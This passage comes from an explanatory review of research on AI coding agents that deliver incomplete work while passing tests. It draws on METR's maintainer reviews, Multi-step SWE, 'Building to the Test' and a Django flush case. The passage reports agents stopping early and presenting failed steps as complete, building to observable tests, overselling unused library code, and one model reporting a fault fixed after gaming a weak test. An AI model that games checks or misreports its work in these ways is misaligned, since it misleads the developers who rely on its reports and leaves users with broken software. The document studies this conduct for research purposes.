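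In that case, a poor fit with existing code produces wrong results, but in general the link between messy structure and failure is weak. Across the benchmark, the correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was practically zero (−0.018). The number of lines had a stronger correlation, at −0.212. Messy structure is still a problem for whoever maintains the program, but on these figures it does not explain why behaviour is missing.

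### Compared with human code

The researchers applied the same two measures to 473 Python projects by human developers, sampling up to 30 versions from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
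| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The average levels are the strongest part of the comparison. Only 18 of the 473 projects are more verbose than the average agent program. A project's popularity makes little difference. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub average 0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion, while projects with 10,000 stars or more average 0.19 and 0.37.

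The growth figures are weaker evidence. Each step for an agent adds a whole new feature to a small program, while each step for a human project is the change between two sampled versions of a codebase that may have two million lines. Human code also becomes more verbose in most projects, nearly as often as agent code does, but much more slowly. Duplication can also be a design choice. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' average, because it contains a separate implementation for each family of models. A fairer comparison would have people write the same 36 programs, with instructions only to make them work.

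Instructions greatly affect the structure of the code. The researchers tried two other prompts on three of the models. One, called anti-slop, lists bad habits to avoid, including giant functions, unnecessary comments and abnormal "extra defensive checks". With this prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. (The paper's abstract puts the reduction at up to a third, but the results table shows erosion falling by 34% to 57%.) So GPT-5.5 can write code about as tidy as that in human projects, but mostly doesn't unless asked. On average, the code still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next about as fast as without the prompt, though GPT-5.4's got cleaner over time.

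The other prompt, plan-first, bears more directly on missing behaviour. It tells the agent to make a plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is fully correct and covers all edge cases, and then tidy it up. The share of checkpoints with all new tests passed fell from 28.1% to 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 26.0% to 21.4% for GPT-5.3 Codex. It rose slightly for GPT-5.4, from 23.5% to 25.0%. All three models did a little better on the core tests. Explicitly asking agents to cover the edge cases thus did not produce more complete features.

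This is weak evidence that such requests are useless. The plan-first prompt contains the same warning against extra defensive checks, and an agent that follows it may leave out a check that an error test requires. The changes are also just three to nine checkpoints per model, which could be chance.

### Stopping early on long specifications

SlopCodeBench's scores don't show whether the agents presented their unfinished features as finished. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) looked at this in much larger jobs in *Multi-step SWE*. Their benchmark has 69 tasks with a total of 574 steps, and the agent gets two to four hours per step. In one task, the agent must write an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 in Java, then update it for versions 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. For each version, it receives the official manual and some sample tests. Hidden tests then check the result, including whether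 the interpreter rejects faulty programs. As in SlopCodeBench, the agent builds on its own code throughout.

Each step in the benchmark is based on an existing standard, release history or program, and experienced engineers checked that every tested behaviour was either stated in that material or followed from it. A short request therefore can't explain what agents leave out. The benchmark measures how well they meet stated requirements spread over long documents, which should be easier than guessing unstated ones.

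Opus 5.5 had the best results of nine models. It passed 56.8% of the steps but completed a whole task in only 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some of that difference must come from faults carried over from earlier steps, and some from hard tasks being hard at every step. The study can't separate the two because it never started agents from a correct version of the earlier steps.

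Agents seldom ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the models, the typical failed step ended with 77 to 93 minutes left. Zeng and colleagues had Opus 5.5 sort a sample of 2,157 final messages without telling it which model had written them or whether the step had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. It gave the time limit as a reason in only 3%, and the rest ended without a final report.

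An agent's report of success was weak evidence that a step was complete. When an agent reported success without reservation, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. This failure rate differed widely between models. It was 26% for Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model exceeded 37%. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that its newer models are more honest about their code. An omission that the agent clearly admits is not shallow completion, although the two models could have used the remaining time to fix the gaps they had found.

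The 52% is not a rate of shallow completion, because about a fifth of all the steps ask the agent to make existing code faster, and full credit requires a greater gain in speed than the researchers' own solution achieved. In 88.2% of the optimisation steps that fell short, the code produced correct output but was too slow, so an agent that called the work complete had not left anything out. Across all models, agents solved 5.1% of the tasks closest to ordinary feature work, in which they add the capabilities of later releases, compared with 15.0% of the optimisation tasks.

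In a task to build a layout engine for web pages, Fable 5.1 passed all the sample tests but sized floats (elements that text flows around) incorrectly. Two sample tests covered floats, compared with 22 in the hidden suite. Agents typically stopped once the sample tests, or tests they had written themselves, all passed. Tests that an agent writes are based on its own reading of the specification, so they can't expose a misreading. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program output "not a number" where the documentation called for zero. It accepted this because the previous version did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Passing runs lasted about as long as failing ones and differed mainly in what the agent compared its work with. In a successful run of a task on encrypted connections, for instance, Opus 5.5 set up an independent conformance suite and fixed the bugs it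 revealed.

### Applications judged by use

SlopCodeBench's agents write programs that respond to typed commands or network requests, so a missing progress indicator or a button that ignores the keyboard can't affect the scores. Zeng and colleagues list user interfaces as a future extension. These failures show up when somebody uses the finished application, which is how Columbia DAPLab found its nine patterns. The table gives the group's example of each pattern. The right-hand column is inferred from the example and is not part of the group's findings.

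| Pattern | Example | Visible on a first try? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | A calendar has the right dates, but in a single vertical line instead of a grid | Yes |
| State management | A user drags one task below another, and the list ends up in the wrong order | Yes, for anyone who drags a task |
| Business logic | A 10% discount on orders over $40 applies only to single items over $40 | Only with certain carts |
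| Data management | The code looks up a ticket with the wrong one of two identifiers | Yes |
| External services | The agent uses a placeholder key, the call fails, and the user gets a stock sentence instead of a summary | Perhaps not, since a summary appears |
| Security | Regular users get answers drawn from private administrators' code | No |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same setup code | No |
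| Codebase awareness | The agent writes its own text-comparison algorithm although a library exists | No |
| Error handling | A failed request leaves the page waiting forever | Only when a request fails |

Most of the patterns that are visible at once are plain failures, and a developer would send the work back. The stock summary ("Today was a good day…") is the clearest case of shallow completion, because it makes a feature that has never worked appear to work. The group's three main findings were the patterns in error handling, business logic and codebase awareness. It also observed that failures increased with the number of files in a project. Business logic is doubtful as a case of shallow completion, because the agent in the discount example knew the rule and misapplied it, which is a bug by the definition used here.

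Some 2026 benchmarks automate this kind of trial. *VISTA* (2026) gives an agent a design for an application of several pages, including its layouts, its components and how they should respond to the user. The agent must build a running web or Android application, sometimes with a server and database, which is then evaluated in a browser or on a simulated phone. For web applications, the design comes in three versions: text alone, text with screenshots, and both with a structured description of each page. Comparing the results can show whether an agent left out an element because the request gave too little detail. If the agent omits the element when it has only the text but builds it when it also has the screenshot, it lacked information. If it omits the element both times, the short request doesn't explain the omission. *WebGameBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to browser games.

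LibraryDesignBench measures how well agents design libraries (packages of reusable code) that other agents can use. In the results Snorkel AI lists, Opus 5.5 leads with a pass rate of 48.9%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 47.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 45.1%. A library that passes may still be awkward for people, because an agent that gets an error from a badly designed library can read the source code and try again.

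## Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

Hidden tests check what a program does. The maintainers of an established project also care about how the code is written, because they will have to change it later. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), they consider whether a contribution fits the project's conventions, design and architecture as well as whether it works. METR has twice compared the two standards on the same work. In its first study, an agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs, and none of the pull requests that METR reviewed was ready to merge.

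### Fifteen pull requests, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, used 18 issues (requests for a fix or a feature) from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about eight million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, in a basic harness. METR used the developers' tests as hidden tests and excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

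The 38% pass rate has a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then took one run for each of 15 issues, read each pull request in full, and looked for five kinds of fault. A pull request with any of these faults did not count as mergeable.

| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| No adequate tests for major parts | 91% | 100% |
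| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, linting (automatic style checks) or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

All 15 had at least three of these faults. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a pull request mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original developers spent on an average issue, so the agent's work was useful but far from finished. The last four faults were about as common in runs that passed as in runs that failed. Only four runs passed, so 75% of them is just three pull requests, but there is no sign that passing the tests indicates much about anything except core functionality.

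In one example METR published, the issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string and treats each visible character, even a compound emoji, as one unit. The agent's function passed a very thorough set of 26 tests, but it was longer than the human version, checked the types of its inputs unnecessarily, and counted the characters itself although the project already had a function for that. The pull request fell short because the code fitted poorly into the project and came without tests or documentation.

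The hypothesis example is closer to shallow completion. The tool generates test data from Python types, and a user reported that it failed on type aliases, which give an existing type a new name. The agent's fix looks up the underlying type, so the user's example works. But users can also register their own rule for a type, and the fix ignores any rule registered for an alias. A comment under the issue had suggested treating aliases much like a similar kind of type and linked to the existing code. METR estimated the repair time at 20 minutes.

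The agent's instructions told it to run the project's linting steps, so its formatting errors broke an explicit instruction. The instructions did not mention documentation, but the agent could have learned what was expected from the rest of the project. METR points out that both projects are large and mature, with unusually high standards, and that agents may do better on projects with lower standards. METR's review also has a weakness, since its researchers were not maintainers of these projects and knew that an agent had written the code.

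### Blind review by maintainers

METR corrected both weaknesses in a second study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches, or sets of code changes, that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The changes are small, averaging about 17 lines in the human solutions.

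The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without knowing which patches came from people. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks were not available for such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favours the agents.

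The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged every one of them. This doesn't mean that a third of the human work was bad. On average, the maintainers rated these patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that reviewers often disagree about final details. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by that of the human patches:

adjusted merge rate = share of problems with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68

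Suppose an agent attempts 100 problems and passes the tests on 60, and maintainers accept 24 of its patches. Its test score is 36 percentage points higher than its raw merge rate. Its adjusted merge rate is 24 ÷ 0.68, or 35%, which reduces the difference to 25 points. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The real results were similar to this example. Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 points higher than the adjusted merge rate (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the raw merge rate. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. The Decoder also reported about half, while LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reported between half and two-thirds, which matches METR's unadjusted rates.

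Because the baseline comes from 47 patches, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for such work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. In the example, that would put the gap between 16 and 30 points, which leaves little doubt that a gap exists, though its size is uncertain. METR found a gap in each project, of 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the pytest figure may partly reflect that person's strictness.

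Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good and bad style come down to the maintainer's opinion. Much of this objection fails because maintainers applied the same opinions to the baseline human patches, which did better. Some of it still holds because, as METR concedes, maintainers may have recognised AI-written patches by their style, or human ones because they were already in the project. A maintainer who dislikes harmless habits of AI-written code would widen the gap between the two.

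METR also converted the results into task lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had a 50% chance of passing the tests on problems that take a person about 50 minutes. It had the same chance of satisfying the maintainers on problems that take about 8 minutes. Both estimates are rough because most problems in SWE-bench Verified fall within a narrow range of lengths.

### Reasons for rejection, and the trend

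The main reason maintainers gave for each rejection was that the patch did not correctly solve the problem (a failure of core functionality), that it broke other code, or that its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Rejections for core functionality are the closest to shallow completion, since the patch passed the tests but a person who knew the project found it unfinished. A rejection for quality is more like the second CSV writer in the shop's code, which works but leaves the shop with two to maintain.

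The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests and failed on core functionality. Similarly, in SlopCodeBench, half-done features became more common as weak models improved. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet. It mainly improved by passing the tests on problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed them, with patches that drew complaints only about quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

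If training improves test scores more than other qualities of the code, the gap between test scores and merge rates should grow over time. Test scores rose faster than adjusted merge rates by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5, this could be chance. When METR left out GPT-5, because it had not been the best model at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. METR calls the result weak evidence, and five models are probably too few to provide stronger evidence.

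### One attempt and no feedback

METR's most important caveat is that the comparison is unequal. Human developers usually submit a patch, get comments and revise it, so the human patches in the study had already been through review. The agents had one attempt and no feedback. Nobody knows how many human first drafts the four maintainers would have accepted. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot pass review, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with quality and project standards.

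This is a strong objection to reading the 24 points as a measure of ability. It matters less for shallow completion, which concerns what an agent submits as finished, not what it could produce after a reviewer has listed the faults. Giving feedback also takes maintainers' time, and *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* describes projects where the growing number of open pull requests already strains maintainers' capacity to review them.

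*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later benchmark that gives agents some of the information METR's agents had to find for themselves. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Each task comes with the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style. The maintainers also decided which faults would stop them from merging a solution. A solution with any such fault scores zero, and the others get a weighted score for correctness and quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The guidelines were not enough for models to do well on tasks this hard, but the size of their effect is unknown because Cognition did not publish results without them.

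One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The project's maintainer counted this as a reason not to merge, and no test of the current output could have detected it.

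METR's figures are also getting old. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and newer models do better on FrontierCode. LLM Reference, a site that collects Cognition's published results, lists scores of 53.4% for Opus 5 and 54.6% for Opus 5.5 on the 100 hardest tasks in the revised benchmark, version 1.1. These scores are not strictly comparable with the one for Opus 4.8, partly because version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. They also come from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and they are quality scores that do not translate directly into a share of merged patches. Still, they suggest that maintainers would accept more patches if METR repeated its study with current models.

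### Tests that fail correct code

Tests that are too strict can also create a gap between test scores and merge decisions. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems when it audited part of SWE-bench Verified, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. In one of the faulty problems, from the Python checker pylint, the tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests run.

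A model may still pass tests that require details missing from the problem description if it remembers the answer from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to `edit_only`, a parameter it associated with a later version of the web framework Django. The tests required that parameter, but the description did not. For some problems, all the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the human solution or exact details of the description. Test scores can therefore be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code.

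These faults matter for METR's second study because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. The sample was small and not random. If counting good patches that strict tests had rejected added ten points to the adjusted merge rate, the gap would shrink from 24 points to 14.

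OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and identified 200 as broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five software engineers also independently reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

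This audit did not automatically count a requirement missing from the prompt as a fault. The investigating agents could read the project, which helped them distinguish gaps a developer could fill using nearby code and conventions from gaps nobody could be expected to fill. This is close to the distinction between an unstated requirement and an unfair test, and it allows a benchmark to keep tests of behaviour like the comma in the CSV export.

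Some tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the label the engineers gave most often, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The true share could be higher, because the audit covered only flagged tasks in depth, and lenient tests don't cause the suspicious failures that draw attention to a task.

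### After the merge

If agents often submit unacceptable code, the projects that merge it might have problems later. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for such problems and found few. The study covers 37,623 pull requests, of which five commercial agents wrote 33,596 and people wrote 4,027. They date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Kraishan followed the merged changes for 90 days and counted reverts, in which a developer undoes an earlier change. The merged shares in the table are calculated from Kraishan's counts.

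| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Reverts within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |

Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones. The odds of a revert were 1.3 times as high for Devin's changes as for human ones, and the odds for the other three agents did not differ significantly from those for people. None of the five agents produced changes that needed more follow-up work per changed line than human ones did. An automatic search for risky code, such as passwords written into the program, flagged 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, but 9.5% of Claude Code's.

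The measure of follow-up work is kind to large changes:

follow-up rate = 100 × later commits to the most-changed file ÷ lines changed in the pull request

A commit is a saved set of changes. A 50-line pull request that leads to two later commits has a rate of 4 per 100 lines. A 500-line pull request that leads to four later commits has a rate of 0.8, although it led to twice as many. This helps explain why Claude Code, with its very large pull requests, had a median rate of 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. But the result does not depend entirely on dividing by size. When later commits are simply counted, Claude Code and Cursor were still marginally below people, Copilot was lower by a small but clearer margin, and Codex was marginally above.

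Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of commits to the file that the pull request had changed most. Such a commit might undo somebody else's change to the same file, and a developer who rewrites a bad feature instead of reverting it isn't counted. Neither measure can detect missing behaviour that nobody notices within 90 days. If the shop merged the thin CSV export and customers repaired their shifted columns by hand, the export would count as a success. Similarly, the search for risky code can find a password in the program but not a missing check on whose orders the server releases.

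### What people filter out

METR's maintainers judged every patch that passed the tests, while Kraishan's maintenance figures cover only merged pull requests. Before merging, maintainers reject some pull requests and correct others. Suppose an agent submits 100 pull requests and 50 have a serious gap. The maintainers reject 35 of the faulty ones, complete 10 during review and overlook 5, so about 8% of the 65 they merge are faulty. Now suppose people submit 100 pull requests and 20 have a serious gap. The maintainers, who are less suspicious of people's work, reject 8, complete 5 and overlook 7, so about 8% of the 92 they merge are faulty. The merged code looks equally good, although the agent's submissions were faulty two and a half times as often.

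Rejection by maintainers could explain Copilot's figures, since projects merged only 43% of its pull requests and reverted those about as often as human ones. It can't explain why Codex had both the highest share merged and the lowest share reverted. Developers may have discarded poor attempts before they opened a pull request, or given Codex easier work, or Codex may have written good code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that, for some tools, projects merged agent changes more often when a developer submitted them than when the agent opened the pull request, and suggests this may be because developers selected which changes to submit.

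Kraishan also thinks that users may give agents bounded, well-specified tasks, and says that the study can't separate the effect of this from the effect of code quality. A task that spells out every requirement leaves little room for shallow completion. The projects also differ. The human pull requests come from 810 projects that also received agent work, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests come from those projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such pooled comparisons mix differences in how agents behave with differences in which projects adopt them.

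Comparisons within the same projects are less favourable to agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two. In one, popular projects accepted agent pull requests less often than human ones. In the other, the same developers had fewer pull requests merged when they used Claude Code than when they wrote the code themselves. However, a lower merge rate does not always mean the code was worse. Researchers who examined rejected agent pull requests by hand found that most had been abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed builds or tests. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a 46.41% rejection rate for fixes proposed by agents, with reasons including irrelevance and technical problems with the agent's provider.

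In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow code, projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Much of this gap seems to come from people who merge their own work, since someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the human ones. Among pull requests that a reviewer had approved, the merge rates were almost identical, at 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Among those without an approval, the rates were 12% and 61%.

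If the shop's only developer tries the export button once and puts it into service, nobody rejects the code or completes it before customers use it. METR's reviews of first attempts are then a better guide to what those customers get than Kraishan's figures for merged code, although a small shop may not need everything scikit-learn's maintainers would ask for.

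## What agents deliver when they can run the tests

In most of the studies described so far, agents could not run the tests that scored their work. In ordinary projects they usually can, and they can use failing tests to find what is still missing. In an experiment that Microsoft researchers published in June 2026, the tested behaviour became almost complete once agents ran the tests. But in seven of the twelve runs with access to the tests, the agent put some of that behaviour in a demonstration page, and the matching part of the product it was supposed to build was either unused or missing.

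### One table, eighteen attempts

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had agents rebuild a table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made parts for web pages. Users can sort the table's rows, select them, resize the columns and move around with the arrow keys. The original works with React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to make a version for another framework, Angular. The researchers told the agents to build a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" that other developers could add to their own pages, and ruled out "monolithic demos". The shop, for instance, could use such a library to make its orders page sortable without writing sorting code.

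The agents had the original's source code, about 5,800 lines, as their specification. The copy should do whatever the original does, so there is little room for argument about unstated requirements. The researchers scored the results with 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, all of which the original passes. One test clicks the same column heading twice and checks that the order is now descending. The tests also need a demonstration page that uses the library, because they can only click on a table that a page displays.

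Both agents used Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line harness, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts under each of three sets of instructions:

- Without the tests, the agent had to check its work against the original and stop when it believed the library was complete.
- With the tests and a warning, it could run all 222 tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
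- With the tests and no warning, the agent had to fix whatever failed, run the tests again, and stop when they passed and it had covered what the task required.

| Instructions | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Library parts unused or missing, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tests | Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Without the tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests and a warning | Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
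| Tests and a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests, no warning | Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. Their unit tests, which call pieces of code directly, did not cover what happens when somebody clicks, drags or presses keys. The agent considered a fuller test in a browser in only one of the six runs, and decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". The library from that run was the best of the six but still failed 33 tests. This fits Greenblatt's report that models are reluctant to test their work from end to end.

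These six scores are slightly uncertain. The agents had left no demonstration page that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library. In one case their page supplied keyboard behaviour that the library lacked, and removing that behaviour lowered the score from 170 to 148. They estimated the remaining error at one to eight behaviours per run, which is too small to explain the gap.

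### The library audit

Eleven of the twelve runs with access to the tests scored 221 or 222. Those scores do not show whether the tested code is in the library or in the demonstration page. If the sorting code is only in the demonstration page, the table there sorts and the tests pass, but a shop that installs the library gets a table that doesn't sort.

Ma and colleagues therefore audited four parts of each library: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part they looked for library code that does the work itself, such as tracking which rows a user has selected, and did not count code that only draws a checkbox. They then checked whether the demonstration page uses the library's code when it runs. They classed a part as unused if the library had working code for it but the page had its own copy, and as missing if the library had no such code. Any apparent use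 of the library counted in the agent's favour, so the audit is more likely to overlook a problem than to report a false one.

Of the 48 parts in the twelve runs, 12 were unused and 8 were missing. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.5 delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library.

To check these verdicts, the researchers ran an ablation, replacing the library's code with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests to see which ones depended on it. In one GPT-5.5 run, for example, the library had a function that sets a column's width, but the page had its own, which adds the distance dragged to the current width and enforces a minimum. All 29 resizing tests passed both before and after the researchers disabled the library's function. In an Opus 4.7 run that also passed all 29, the page did call the library, and disabling the corresponding function made 12 tests fail.

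The Opus run is the control, and it shows that the change breaks a library the page depends on. The researchers disabled all 12 unused parts in this way, and no test result changed. Two further controls, both for keyboard navigation, lost 15 and 7 of their 34 passing tests.

The ablation proves that the tests never depended on the unused code, but not that the code is faulty. Each of these runs was scored on the agent's own page, so nobody knows whether sorting would work for a shop that installed one of those libraries. That uncertainty doesn't apply to the eight missing parts.

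### Did the tests cause it?

The zeros for the runs without the tests are weaker evidence than they look. An agent that builds no demonstration page can't mistakenly put the library's behaviour in it, and the researchers connected their own pages to the libraries. One of the Opus libraries had no arrow-key navigation of its own, but the audit did not count this against it. The fairest comparison is between what the libraries contained. All six libraries that agents wrote without the tests had working code for selection, sorting and resizing, while two that GPT-5.5 wrote with the tests had no working code for any of these features.

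In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It opened the test tool's help page and finished in about nine minutes with a real library that scored 161, much like the libraries from runs without the tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that the problem is triggered by running the tests rather than just having access to them. That is plausible, but it rests on one short run.

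The tests also did a lot of good. Scores rose from an average of 170 without them to 221 or 222 in every run that used them. In four of its six runs with access, Opus 4.7 passed every test and delivered a library with all four parts connected, a better result than any run without the tests. It worked much longer for this, between 65 and 221 minutes compared with 17 to 27, and ran the tests between 35 and 114 times. But even these four libraries had no unit tests and lacked the package file that lets other developers install a library. All three Opus libraries from runs without the tests had both. (The missing package file is partly due to the tool the agent chose to set up the project.)

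The researchers call this pattern "building to the test": the agent satisfies an honest test suite but leaves the requested product unused, unfinished or absent. They distinguish it from reward hacking because a correct library passes every test and the tests reward no false behaviour. The table on the page does sort, unlike an export that always outputs the text one test expects. In one of the runs with three missing parts, however, GPT-5.5 had stated that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which comes close to reward hacking that exploits what the tests can't detect. But stated plans don't reliably predict the result. Opus 4.7 also wrote of finding "the minimum implementation needed" to satisfy the tests, in a run where it connected all four parts.

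Some of the final reports clearly oversold the work. The agent that wrote the single file reported "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing". Another listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among its work. Those services existed, but nothing on the page used them, and a developer who read the list next to a perfect test score would assume the tests had covered them.

Ma and colleagues attribute both kinds of result to a more general lack of "validation self-awareness". A competent developer tries a product the way its users will, without being asked. The researchers argue that the agents lack this habit, not the ability, because an agent that runs the tests 114 times can plainly check its work. But running someone else's tests doesn't show that the agent could have designed them. The run in which the agent considered a browser test and rejected it is better evidence for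 a missing habit, but there was only one such run.

The experiment covers one task, two agents and three runs for each combination of agent and instructions. Opus 4.7 bypassed parts of its library in two of the three runs without the warning and in none of the runs with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. The researchers say they don't know how common the pattern is or whether training produced it.

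The task also matters because it gave the agents a second place to put the code. A test of the shop's export button would press the button on the real orders page, so it would test the requested feature itself. This form of building to the test is a risk when a product can only run inside something else that the agent also writes, such as a demonstration page or a small sample program.

Even within this task, the risk varied by feature. Keyboard navigation stayed connected in 10 of the 11 runs that had a demonstration page. In Angular, a page gets this kind of behaviour by attaching a ready-made piece to the table, but its own code has to call services for sorting and selection. Ma and colleagues suggest that this difference may be the reason, but they did not test it.

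### A flush that still does nothing

A test can also pass when the requested change is missing. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traces an example in the web framework Django. Programs often hold output in memory and send it in batches. A developer who wants a progress message to appear at once calls flush, which sends whatever is waiting. Django wraps the output of its command-line tools in an object with its own write and flush operations. The reported fault was that calling flush on the wrapper did not reach the underlying output, so the repair should pass the call on.

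The project's official test does the following:

1. It writes "Working...".
2. It calls flush.
3. It writes "OK".
4. It checks whether the real output has received a flush.

Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, left the wrapper's flush unchanged and made every write send its own flush. The write in the first step therefore triggers a flush, which is on record by the fourth step. The test passes, although the second step still does nothing. The model ran the test and, after it passed, reported the fault as fixed.

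Gao demonstrated the fault by clearing the record after a write and calling flush, which produced no new entry. A second check used an output object that can write but has no flush operation. Django had always accepted such objects, but with Qwen's repair the first write to one causes an error.

| Version of the code | Official test | Calling flush works | Output without a flush operation |
|---|---|---|---|
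| Before the repair | Fails | No | Works |
| Django's own repair | Passes | Yes | Works |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Passes | No | Error |
| Devstral Small 2 | Passes | Yes | Works |

Qwen's repair makes every write send its text immediately, so the person who wanted to see "Working..." on time would probably see it. But the repair also breaks programs that worked before.

The official test was even weaker, because it didn't depend on the call to flush that it was supposed to check. When Gao removed the test's second step, so that nothing called flush, the correct repairs still passed. Python flushes an output object when discarding it, and the test counted that flush too.

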